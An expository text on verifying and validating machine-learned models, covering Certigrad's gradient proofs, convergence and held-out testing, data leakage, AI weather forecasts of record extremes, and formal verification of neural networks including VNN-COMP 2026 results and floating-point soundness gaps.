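Someone wrote the rules in CovidSim, even if the program was the only complete description of them. A learned model instead gets its rules from training, which produces a formula with perhaps millions of numbers that no one chose. Dividing such a system into code, a fitted function and a task helps show what verification and validation can still do.

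### Code, fitted function and task

Suppose a team trains a neural network to predict the temperature along a heated rod from the rod's length, its conductivity and the heat supplied. The code is the software that trains and runs the network. The fitted function is the formula that training produces, with every parameter fixed. The task is what the team wants done, such as predicting the temperatures of real rods to within a degree.

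| Part | What the team can check it against | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The mathematics of the layers, the loss and the training steps | A wrong formula for how the loss changes with a weight |
| Fitted function | Usually only examples | Large errors on rods unlike the examples |
| Task | Measurements from the intended use | Training data from a simulation that ignores heat lost through the sides |

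Correct training code can produce a wrong function. If a tenth of the training temperatures are in Fahrenheit and the rest in Celsius, the code will fit the mixture as well as it can.

Faulty code can also produce a good function. Suppose the software mistakenly multiplies every input by 1.01, both in training and in use. Training can cancel this exactly by making the first-layer weights about 1% smaller, much as calibration hid a similar mistake in the rod program. The fault then has no effect until someone loads the weights into software without the fault.

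The fitted function is the hardest part to check, because there is often no specification for it. Nobody can write down exactly which arrays of pixels show a tumour, which is why people train networks on examples. People can sometimes write a partial specification, for instance that a tiny change in the input must not change the answer, and in some cases they can prove that a network meets it. A network that replaces an equation solver is easier to check, because the equation defines what the network should compute.

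### A proof about training

The code, at least, can be fully specified and proved to meet its specification. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) present Certigrad, a machine-learning system written in Lean. They describe it as the first to be developed using machine-checked proof.

Selsam and colleagues wanted a proof because bugs in training software are easy to mistake for other problems. If the loss stops falling, the cause could be a bug, noisy data, an unsuitable network or poor training settings. In one case, a model built with Theano, then a widely used machine-learning library, kept diverging in the middle of training. Theano's developers had to run experiments and compare other systems before they agreed that the library probably had a bug, and they still had not found its cause when the paper was written.

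Certigrad's theorem is about the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the loss changes with each parameter. Some models make random draws while they run, so their loss is an average over those draws, and the software can only estimate its gradient from a sample. The theorem states that the estimate is unbiased:

average of the computed gradient = gradient of the average loss.

If the software computed slopes that were too steep on average, or had the wrong sign, no proof of this statement could exist.

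A small example from the paper illustrates how a proof attempt exposes a mistake. The function log(1 + eˣ), common in neural networks, has the slope eˣ/(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer types 1/(1 + eˣ) instead and tries to prove it correct. Lean works out the true slope and leaves the programmer to prove that

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ),

which is false for every x except zero. The right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have typed. A test at x = 0 would have missed the mistake, because both formulas give one half there. Selsam and colleagues made two mistakes of their own in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results for reuse, and the proof exposed both.

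They then used Certigrad to train a network on images of handwritten digits. The loss fell at the same rate as with TensorFlow, a standard library, and each pass through the data took 7% longer.

Certigrad's proof has gaps like those in LeanLJ. Ugwuanyi and colleagues, who developed LeanLJ, name Certigrad as the closest model for their approach. Certigrad's theorem is about real numbers, but the software uses floating-point numbers. To save time, the software also uses Eigen for matrix operations, an ordinary library that nobody had proved correct. The theorem also has preconditions, such as the existence of certain slopes and integrals, which someone has to prove for each new network. Selsam and colleagues wrote a tool that did this for the network they trained.

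Even without these gaps, the theorem would cover only the code. It guarantees that each training step uses a correct estimate of the gradient on whatever data the user supplies, even data that mixes Fahrenheit and Celsius. It does not guarantee that the steps lead to a low loss, or that a function with a low loss gives correct answers on new inputs.

### Convergence tests without a known rate

The most sensitive test of the rod program was to halve the grid spacing and check that the error fell to a quarter. Jakeman and colleagues find three difficulties with this test when a network replaces the program.

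Usually no theory predicts how fast a network's error should fall as training data is added, except when the function it is learning belongs to certain special classes. Without such a theory, if doubling the number of training rods cuts the error by a tenth, nobody can tell whether that is the right rate or a sign of a bug.

It is also unclear what to refine in a network. A difference scheme has a grid spacing, but a network has a number of training examples, a number of layers and a width for each layer, with no general procedure for increasing them together.

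Finally, the error often levels off. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, and it can get stuck where every small step raises the loss or barely changes it, although much better parameters exist elsewhere. A network of fixed size may also be unable to represent the true function exactly. Suppose the network's typical error after training on N rods is 0.5 + 10/√N degrees. With 400 rods the error is 1.0 degree, with 1,600 it is 0.75, and with a million it is still 0.51. In the rod program, an error that levelled off at about 1% revealed a wrong conductivity in the code, but a network's error can level off even if every line of code is right, so levelling off is much weaker evidence of a bug.

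For some learned models, theory does predict a convergence rate. Jakeman and colleagues mention Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions, and polynomial expansions. Developers can compare the measured rate for these models with the predicted one, as they would for a difference scheme.

For other models they recommend running convergence tests anyway and reporting the results. If the error falls in proportion to 1/√N, as it does in many sampling problems, more data will probably help. If it has levelled off, the developers may need a different network. They also recommend repeating the training with different data samples and random starting values, to find out how much the error depends on chance.

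Another of their recommendations resembles a manufactured solution. The team gives one network random weights, uses it to generate inputs and outputs, and trains a second network of the same design on them. The second network could in principle match the first exactly, so any remaining error must come from the training, the limited data or a bug. Comparing the two networks' predictions is safer than comparing their weights, because reordering the units in a layer changes the weights but not the function the network computes.

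Solution verification is harder still. Richardson extrapolation requires the error to shrink smoothly at a known rate, but retraining a network on more data changes its prediction partly at random. According to Jakeman and colleagues, solution verification for learned models currently consists of measuring the error on held-out data. They consider this insufficient because it does not show how the error would change with more data or a larger network. The held-out error is also an average over many rods, so it does not give the error for the rod at hand.

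If a network replaces an equation solver, a team can still put its answer back into the equation, because the residual check doesn't depend on how the answer was produced. A small residual is as informative as before, but a large one may not mean the answer is far off. Suppose the network's temperatures are wrong by only 0.1 degrees, alternating between too high and too low from one grid point to the next. With a hundred intervals, the central difference divides these jumps by h², and the residual comes to about four times the largest heat supply. If the network learned directly from measurements instead, there is no equation to check its answer against.

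### What a held-out test shows

Suppose the team tests its network on 10,000 rods not used in training, counts any error above one degree as a failure, and finds no failures. As with random tests of a program, the team can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, or three rods in 10,000, because a network that failed that often would pass all 10,000 tests only about 5% of the time.

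The team can obtain this strong result without understanding how the network works, but the 10,000 cases must be independent. If they were 100 readings from each of 100 rods, and the network tended to be right or wrong about a whole rod, the effective number of cases would be closer to 100 and the bound closer to 3%.

The test rods must also come from the same distribution as the rods in the intended use. Suppose the network fails on every copper rod, and one rod in 10,000 from the team's supplier is copper. The test then has a 37% chance of including no copper rods. If it includes none, the network passes. The bound of 0.03% is true for the supplier's rods, where the failure rate is 0.01%, but the failure rate is 100% for a customer who uses only copper.

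A model can also fail gradually as conditions move away from the data. The rod that lost heat through its sides, with its heating pattern stretched to fit a length L, has a temperature in the middle of

105L² / (1 + 0.05L²).

Suppose the team's data cover only rods between 0.9 and 1.1 long, and the team fits a two-parameter formula, 100 × L¹·⁹⁰⁵. The formula is accurate to about 0.1 degrees over that range, so it would pass every held-out test from that range with a one-degree limit. For a rod of length 2, it predicts about 375 degrees, but the true value is 350.

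A held-out test can therefore validate the model only for its original use, and only if the test temperatures were measured on real rods and accuracy to within one degree is enough for that use.

It measures the fitted function rather than the software, so it isn't code verification either. Software that multiplied every input by 1.01 could pass with a perfect score.

### When test data leak into training

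The 0.03% bound also assumes no leakage, meaning that no information about the test cases got into the training.

An ordinary random split can make the test error misleadingly low. Suppose the team has ten thermometer readings from each of 1,000 rods, knows each rod's serial number but not its exact conductivity, and holds out a random tenth of the readings for testing. Nearly every rod in the test data then also has readings in the training data. From those readings, the network can learn to associate each serial number with that rod's conductivity, and so predict the held-out readings well. It has no such readings for a rod with a new serial number, so its error there will be larger than the test error. Splitting the data by rod instead of by reading would have avoided this.

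Leakage has damaged research in many fields. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compiled 22 articles, from 17 fields, that had analysed reproducibility problems in 294 papers using machine learning, and argued that science based on machine learning faces a reproducibility crisis. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) report these figures in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* and list leakage among the common causes, along with poor data and too little testing on outside data. The count includes only papers that somebody had examined, so it does not measure how common leakage is overall.

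### Faster than what?

A sound held-out test can still support a wrong conclusion. Many researchers train networks to solve differential equations, mainly hoping to get answers faster than with standard methods. They may measure the network's error correctly but compare its speed unfairly.

For the rod, suppose a team trains a network on data generated with a grid of a million intervals, and its predictions are accurate to 1.3 degrees. The network will run far faster than the program that made the data. But the difference scheme also gets within 1.3 degrees with only eight intervals, and solving the resulting seven equations might be faster than running the network. McGreivy and Hakim point out that comparing speeds at different accuracies could make a method seem much faster than itself.

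They therefore set two rules for comparing a machine-learning method fairly with a standard one: the two must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be efficient for the equation being solved. They searched for every paper that used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluid flow and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, and 60 of those 76 (79%) broke at least one rule. Papers that followed the rules tended to report smaller gains.

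McGreivy and Hakim made these judgements themselves, but they tested some by repeating the comparisons in ten papers, mostly highly cited ones, with stronger standard methods. In nine, the stronger method was at least a hundred times as fast as the standard method the paper had used. It beat the learned solver in seven. The learned solver kept its advantage in the other three, which include the most cited of the 76 papers.

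The ten papers were not a random sample, and the review covers only work published by early 2024 in one branch of physics. It also leaves out a popular type of network whose loss includes the equation being solved, because standard methods were already known to outperform it on these problems. Jakeman and colleagues cite the same study's finding that 94.8% of 232 abstracts reported only positive results. A reader of this literature could easily overestimate how often learned solvers succeed.

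The speed comparisons also leave out the time spent generating the data and training the network. That time matters little if people use the network millions of times, but it can exceed the time saved if they need only a few hundred solutions.

### Weather stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting is a good place to study distribution shift because forecasts are most useful when unprecedented weather is coming. Conventional forecasting programs solve equations for the motion of the air. AI weather models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physics-based model. The version used for training starts in 1979. Researchers usually test the models on years after the training period, which prevents the simplest kind of leakage. The best AI models now often get better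 average scores than the leading physics-based system, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model can forecast a storm stronger than any it has learned from by removing the strong storms from the training data (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*). They used FourCastNet, an AI model trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They made one training set by deleting every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, since lower pressure means a stronger storm. They made another by deleting the same amount of data at random but keeping the strong storms. The other three sets were the full data and two regional versions. The team trained five networks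 on each set, from different random starting values.

All the versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, so a team that looked only at the global score would have missed that the networks trained without strong tropical cyclones failed on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the networks trained on the full data or the randomly reduced data predicted that the pressure would fall below 970 hPa, the level of a Category 5 storm, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days.

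The networks did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. They could still forecast some of the strongest storms there, apparently because they had learned from storms in other oceans. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. They remained in every training set and their pressures can be just as low, but different physical processes drive them. Whether an event is new to a model therefore depends on more than whether a single quantity, such as pressure, is outside the range in the training data.

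Sun and colleagues also checked the forecasts against a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds in a tropical cyclone should nearly balance the pressure differences. ERA5's storms follow this law, but FourCastNet's did not within about 200 km of the centre, even when the network had trained on the full data. Checks like this one need no measurement of the particular storm, so they work as a partial specification for a fitted function.

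The next test, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), was much broader. It compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. The records were the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month in each land square of a 0.25-degree grid. In the ERA5 data for 2020, heat broke these records in 162,751 cases, cold in 32,991 and wind in 53,345. Many of these cases are neighbouring squares in the same heatwave or storm, so there were far fewer independent events.

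The AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES across all the weather of 2020, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. On the record-breaking cases, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast range. The AI models underestimated record heat, and their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts were held near the old record. They also tended to err on the same events, perhaps because they had trained on the same data. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that they are right, as it was for Knight and Leveson's separately written programs. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

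Two groups disputed this conclusion in October 2026. They argued that a model trained to minimize squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees, and the record is 41. The model will forecast 40. If the temperature reaches 42, the forecast is two degrees too low, even though the model represented the probabilities correctly. An evaluation that uses only record-breaking days selects these cases, so it will always find the forecasts too low. HRES is one run of a physical simulation and does not average over possible outcomes, so it can forecast 42.

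Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting days by what happened can mislead, and they added measures that count false alarms. They also expected models that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble with records, because those models learn from the same data. The October studies tested such models. Each model produces an ensemble of several dozen possible forecasts, and the share that break a record is its forecast probability of a record.

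*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it was not. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's score for records by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%. The observed temperature was higher than in every member of the physics-based ensemble in 39–45% of record cases, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, and higher than in every member of WeatherNext 2 in 9–17%.

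A standard statistical correction closes part of that gap. Fitted to the physics-based ensemble's forecasts from earlier years, it reduced the share of records that the ensemble missed completely to 9–16%. But the corrected ensemble then forecast records too often, and its Brier score was still clearly worse than the AI models'.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) used more extreme thresholds. It tested four AI ensembles on 2022 and measured how far each new extreme exceeded the local record, in units of the usual year-to-year variation in monthly extremes. For forecasts two days ahead, the AI models scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old heat record and 55–62% better two units beyond it. The AI models mostly kept an advantage for cold, but the results for wind were mixed, and one of the four models did worse than the physics-based ensemble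 throughout.

The larger figure for heat is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 cases in the year went that far beyond the record, and some of them probably came from the same heatwave. Most of the gain came from cases in which no such extreme occurred. The physics-based ensemble forecast these extremes about eight times as often as they happened, so the AI models scored better mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 real cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse by a related score. Van Velthoven and colleagues report all this and advise caution about the most extreme thresholds.

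The AI models' skill is similarly uneven for tropical cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) studied 178 storms. In the 2025 season, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But FGN and GenCast, another AI ensemble, tended to underestimate the strongest winds, for which the physics-based ensemble was closer to the reference data. A model could therefore be adequate for deciding which coast to warn but not for deciding how strong the shelters must be.

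The result also depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. Thermometers don't cover every grid square, so researchers compare forecasts with reconstructions such as ERA5 or with ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 record heat cases on the grid Wessel and colleagues used, and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Developers had fine-tuned both of Google's models on the operational analysis. When the models were scored against ERA5, their advantage on records became inconsistent, and three days ahead the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score. In 2020, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 but lost when scored against the operational analysis.

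Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly. WeatherNext 2 again had the better Brier score for records, by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead. However, all the ensembles did worse on this test. About half of the station records were higher than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

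These results refute the general claim that AI models cannot forecast heat beyond the local record, at least for 2022, but they do not contradict the findings of Sun and colleagues, who removed a whole kind of storm from the training data. A record temperature in Paris might be ordinary in Seville, and a network trained on global data has examples from both. Van Velthoven and colleagues accept that a new local record need not be new to the model, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out problems beyond the training distribution. They suggest more experiments that remove extreme events and retrain the model, which would test extrapolation more directly than another year of local records.

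## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

A held-out test checks only a sample of a network's possible inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input in a region. Most trained networks have no full specification, so researchers prove that they satisfy partial ones, most often one called robustness.

### Keeping the same label

A network that classifies images computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. Changes too small for a person to notice can sometimes change the label. Robustness means that this cannot happen near a particular input c. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write it as

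‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⟹ arg max f(x) = arg max f(c),

where f(x) is the list of scores and "arg max" picks the label with the highest one. In words, every input within distance ε of c gets the same label as c.

The distance is usually the largest change to any single number in the input. With ε = 1/255, each colour value in an image can change by up to one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Even if each value could only rise one step, fall one step or stay the same, there would be around 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images to test.

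A proof of robustness shows that a network gives nearby images the same label, not that the label is right. A network that labels every image a cat is perfectly robust. If a network mislabels a particular dog as a cat, a proof of robustness shows that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. The choice of ε also matters, because if the allowed change is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, a good network should change its answer.

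To account for correctness, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly within ε. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for networks trained to be easy to certify. One network labelled 83.5% of a standard set of small photos correctly, and its certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 was 66.0%. Another of the same design labelled 57.2% correctly, and its certified accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 35.5%. These percentages are still held-out test results. Each proof covers only the images within ε of one test image, so a new image needs a new proof.

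Scientific networks often have more informative partial specifications. For the network that predicts rod temperatures, a team could try to prove that adding heat never lowers any predicted temperature. Some of the networks in the competition predict settings for a power grid. These settings must satisfy physical constraints, such as balancing the power flowing into and out of each junction. The property to prove is that for every pattern of demand close to a given one, the predicted settings violate these constraints by no more than a stated tolerance. A team can state this property without knowing the best settings.

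### Bounding the output

The simplest way to prove such a property is interval bound propagation, which is abstract interpretation applied to a network. The verifier starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer, through to the output.

A simple example is a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two units that each compute max(0, x). Many networks apply this fixed function, called ReLU, in each layer. The output is one unit's value minus the other's, plus 0.5. We want to prove that the output is never negative, which is true because the two units always have the same value and the output is therefore always 0.5.

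| Range of x | Each unit | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

The calculation in the first row does not prove the property because, as with x − x + 1, the intervals ignore that the two quantities vary together. Halving the range of x halves the overestimate, and the new bounds show that the output is at least 0 on each half. Since the two halves cover every x, this proves the property. Verifiers automate this method, which is called branch and bound. They compute bounds, split any case where the bounds are too loose, and try again.

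Splitting the input ranges works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of 3,072 colour values would create 2³⁰⁷² cases, so tools for image networks usually split on the units instead. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative (off) and otherwise passes its input through unchanged (on). In each case the unit is linear, which makes it easy to handle.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. Instead of a range of numbers, the verifier can keep a straight line above each unit's curve and another below it. Suppose x now runs from −1 to 1. Over this range max(0, x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and never falls below the line αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. Using the lower line for the unit with the plus sign and the upper line for the unit with the minus sign gives

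output ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (α − 0.5)x.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound gets as low as −0.5, no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.5, it is zero for every x, which completes the proof without splitting. A real network has thousands of such slopes, and the verifier adjusts them step by step to make the bound as tight as possible, much as training adjusts weights.

A sound verifier never declares a false property true, and a complete one proves every true property. Intervals without splitting are sound, but they are incomplete because they failed to prove a true property in the first row of the table. When an incomplete method fails like this, the verifier has to return "unknown". Most tools also search for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, because anyone can check it by running the network on that input.

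### Why exact verification is hard

Splitting on the units must finish eventually, because a network with n ReLU units has at most 2ⁿ patterns of on and off. The network is linear within each pattern, so standard methods can check each one quickly. But a network with 300 units can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. No known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think none exists.

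The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle asks for a way to set some variables to 1 (true) or 0 (false) so that a list of conditions all hold. A condition such as "A or B or not C" needs only one ReLU unit:

1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C)).

This value is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One more unit can combine m conditions by adding their values, subtracting m − 1 and replacing any negative result with zero. Its output is 1 only if all the conditions hold. A verifier that could always tell whether the network ever outputs 1 would therefore solve the puzzle.

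However, the network's inputs can also be fractions, which might satisfy conditions that no combination of 0s and 1s can. The construction therefore needs a second output that detects fractions. For each variable x, it can use x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The property to check is then that no input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0. Manino and colleagues repaired the argument with this version of the step after finding that the condition in the original paper holds for every number between 0 and 1 and so excludes no fractions.

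NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them within a limit of about 100 seconds each.

### What the tools managed in 2026

The competition has run every year since 2020. The organisers give each tool a network, a property and a time limit. The tool can report that the property holds, return a counterexample or return no answer. It earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so guessing rarely improves its score.

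The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines adjustable lines with branch and bound on a graphics processor. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It reported that the property held in 1,982 of these and found counterexamples in the other 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Property holds | Counterexample | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
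| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photos, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photos (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first tried to solve the collision-avoidance problems, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, taking no more than two minutes on each problem.

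The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every problem about the largest network, VGG-16, but some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change. It did much worse on the transformers, which are about two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The ones tested had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them further to make them verifiable. These networks labelled about 60% of their test images correctly.

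The 94% figure also depends on who chose the problems. Proposers often removed easy cases, and for one set they included cases that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. These choices could lower the figure, but the winning team had itself proposed seven of the 24 sets in the main track, which could raise it. The same tool won in 2025, when it settled 2,575 problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track had only 16 sets that year, so the higher number in 2026 does not measure progress.

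Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months by having the coding agent Claude Code write it. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers, who include Bak, recorded no wrong answers from it.

### Can the verifiers be trusted?

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that counted as wrong. Agate gave 955 of these answers, which its developer blames on a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and the other five tools 28 between them, including one from the winner. The count includes both declaring a false property true, which makes a verifier unsound, and claiming a counterexample without supplying one that works, which does not.

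The organisers may also have missed some false claims. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so "holds" counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the image transformers, a tool called ACT answered that all 200 properties held and got full marks, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT may have found a better method for transformers, but a tool that always answered "holds" would have got the same score, because the proposers had removed the problems with known counterexamples.

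Two sets of problems help with this. The right answers to the logic puzzles are known from how the networks were built. In the other set, SoundnessBench, the designers hid counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. A more thorough remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, the way Lean's kernel checks proofs.

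Some disagreements come from rounding. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the main track twice. They first accepted only counterexamples that broke the property with no tolerance when they ran them, and then also accepted those that missed by up to a millionth.

| Tool | Wrong answers, exact rule | Wrong answers, near misses accepted |
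|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

If a near miss counts as a counterexample, any tool that answers "holds" for the same problem is marked wrong, even if the property is true. The 2026 rules therefore award points for a near miss in the output but do not count it as evidence against another tool, so two tools can give opposite answers to the same problem and both earn full marks.

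### How small these networks are

The largest current language models have a trillion parameters or more, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and more than ten million times as many as the image transformers in the competition. The competition results are therefore no evidence that today's tools could prove much about a large language model.

Besides the problem of size, there is no obvious way to decide which sentences count as "near" each other. One set of problems in the competition uses a common workaround. Its designers took questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, generated many rewordings, and used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. For each question, they then drew the smallest box containing the lists for all its versions. The property to prove is that a small classifier gives the same label to every point in the box.

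The winner settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving the property for 418 boxes and finding counterexamples in the other 662. However, the proofs cover only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produces the numbers. A new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence.

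### Which network does the proof concern?

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, usually in single precision or lower. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that correct bounds on the exact network may not hold for the deployed one.

Three numbers are enough to show why:

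2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. Single precision cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, just as half precision cannot represent 2,049, so adding 1 rounds back to 2²⁴ and the answer is 0. Double precision can represent the intermediate result and gives 1. Every unit in a network computes a sum like this from its weights and inputs. A correct proof that this particular sum is positive in exact arithmetic would not hold for the same network run in single precision.

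Even a verifier that rounds carefully can give bounds that exclude the deployed network's output. Sound verifiers that use floating point round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up, which guarantees that the interval contains the exact answer. Suppose such a verifier computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 from left to right in single precision. No step needs rounding, so it correctly reports 1. If the deployed network adds 1 to 2²⁴ before subtracting, it gets 0, which is outside the verifier's interval.

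The order of additions is often hard to know because it can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once. On parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next, so the same input may have several possible outputs. Szász and colleagues show that obvious orders, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always give the lowest possible result. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. In their experiments, every verifier they tested approved networks that could behave differently once deployed, which confirms that an attacker could exploit this difference.

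If the network always runs with the same precision, rounding and order of additions, a verifier that follows the same steps gives correct bounds for it. When the order is unknown, the verifier could instead use the standard error bound for dot products, which holds for every order because no product can go through more than n roundings. For the three numbers above, this bound allows an error of about 6 in either direction, so the verifier would correctly decline to certify that the sum is positive. The resulting bounds are looser, and they would not cover a library that replaces the sum with a different algorithm, as some fast methods for image networks do.

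For most networks the rounding error is small, and a property that the exact network satisfies by a large enough margin also holds for the deployed network. If rounding changes each score by at most e, and the highest score in the exact network always exceeds the others by more than 2e, the deployed network must give the same label. The risk that rounding breaks the property is greatest when the margin is thin or when someone has designed the network to deceive.

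Manino and colleagues gathered some evidence on ordinary networks by translating 208 competition problems with known counterexamples into C programs. In all but two, at least one counterexample still violated the property. The check covered only small networks and cases where the property was false. They had no similar way to check proofs that a property holds.

### Proving things about the code itself

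One response is to verify the program that runs, as Boldo and colleagues did for the vibrating string. A neural network written in C is an ordinary program, and several automatic tools can already check C programs that use floating point. To test these tools, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 verification problems in C. The code to be checked ranges from single activation functions, such as ReLU, to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. About half of the properties to be verified are true.

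One of the false claims is that SoftSign never decreases as x increases. SoftSign is the function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. The claim can be proved for exact arithmetic, where a larger x always gives a larger result. In single precision, however, x = 15 gives 0.9375 and x = 15.000003 gives 0.93749994, so the claim is false of the code.

For functions of one variable, Manino and colleagues could establish the right answers by running the code on all of the roughly four billion possible single-precision inputs, which amounts to a proof. A function of two such variables has about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible input pairs, so this approach doesn't extend to whole networks.

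Eight general-purpose verifiers each had 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, they answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest. More than a fifth of the verdicts were therefore wrong, and a user who did not already know the answers could not have told which. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer of a network at a time. They also did not fully support the standard mathematical library, from which many of the programs call functions such as exponentials, but supplying the code for these functions improved the results only slightly.

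Most of these results come from the 2024 versions of the tools. Some tools had improved greatly after an earlier version of the collection was released in 2023, because it gave their developers a target to work towards. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 has since become part of the main annual competition for software verifiers, although Manino and colleagues saw a more moderate effect on the tools this time.

### One definition for running and proving

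A verifier may also prove something true about a slightly different network from the one that was trained. Developers usually write and train a network in PyTorch, a Python library, then export it to a file in a standard format for the verifier. This conversion can alter details such as how the network treats the edges of an image.

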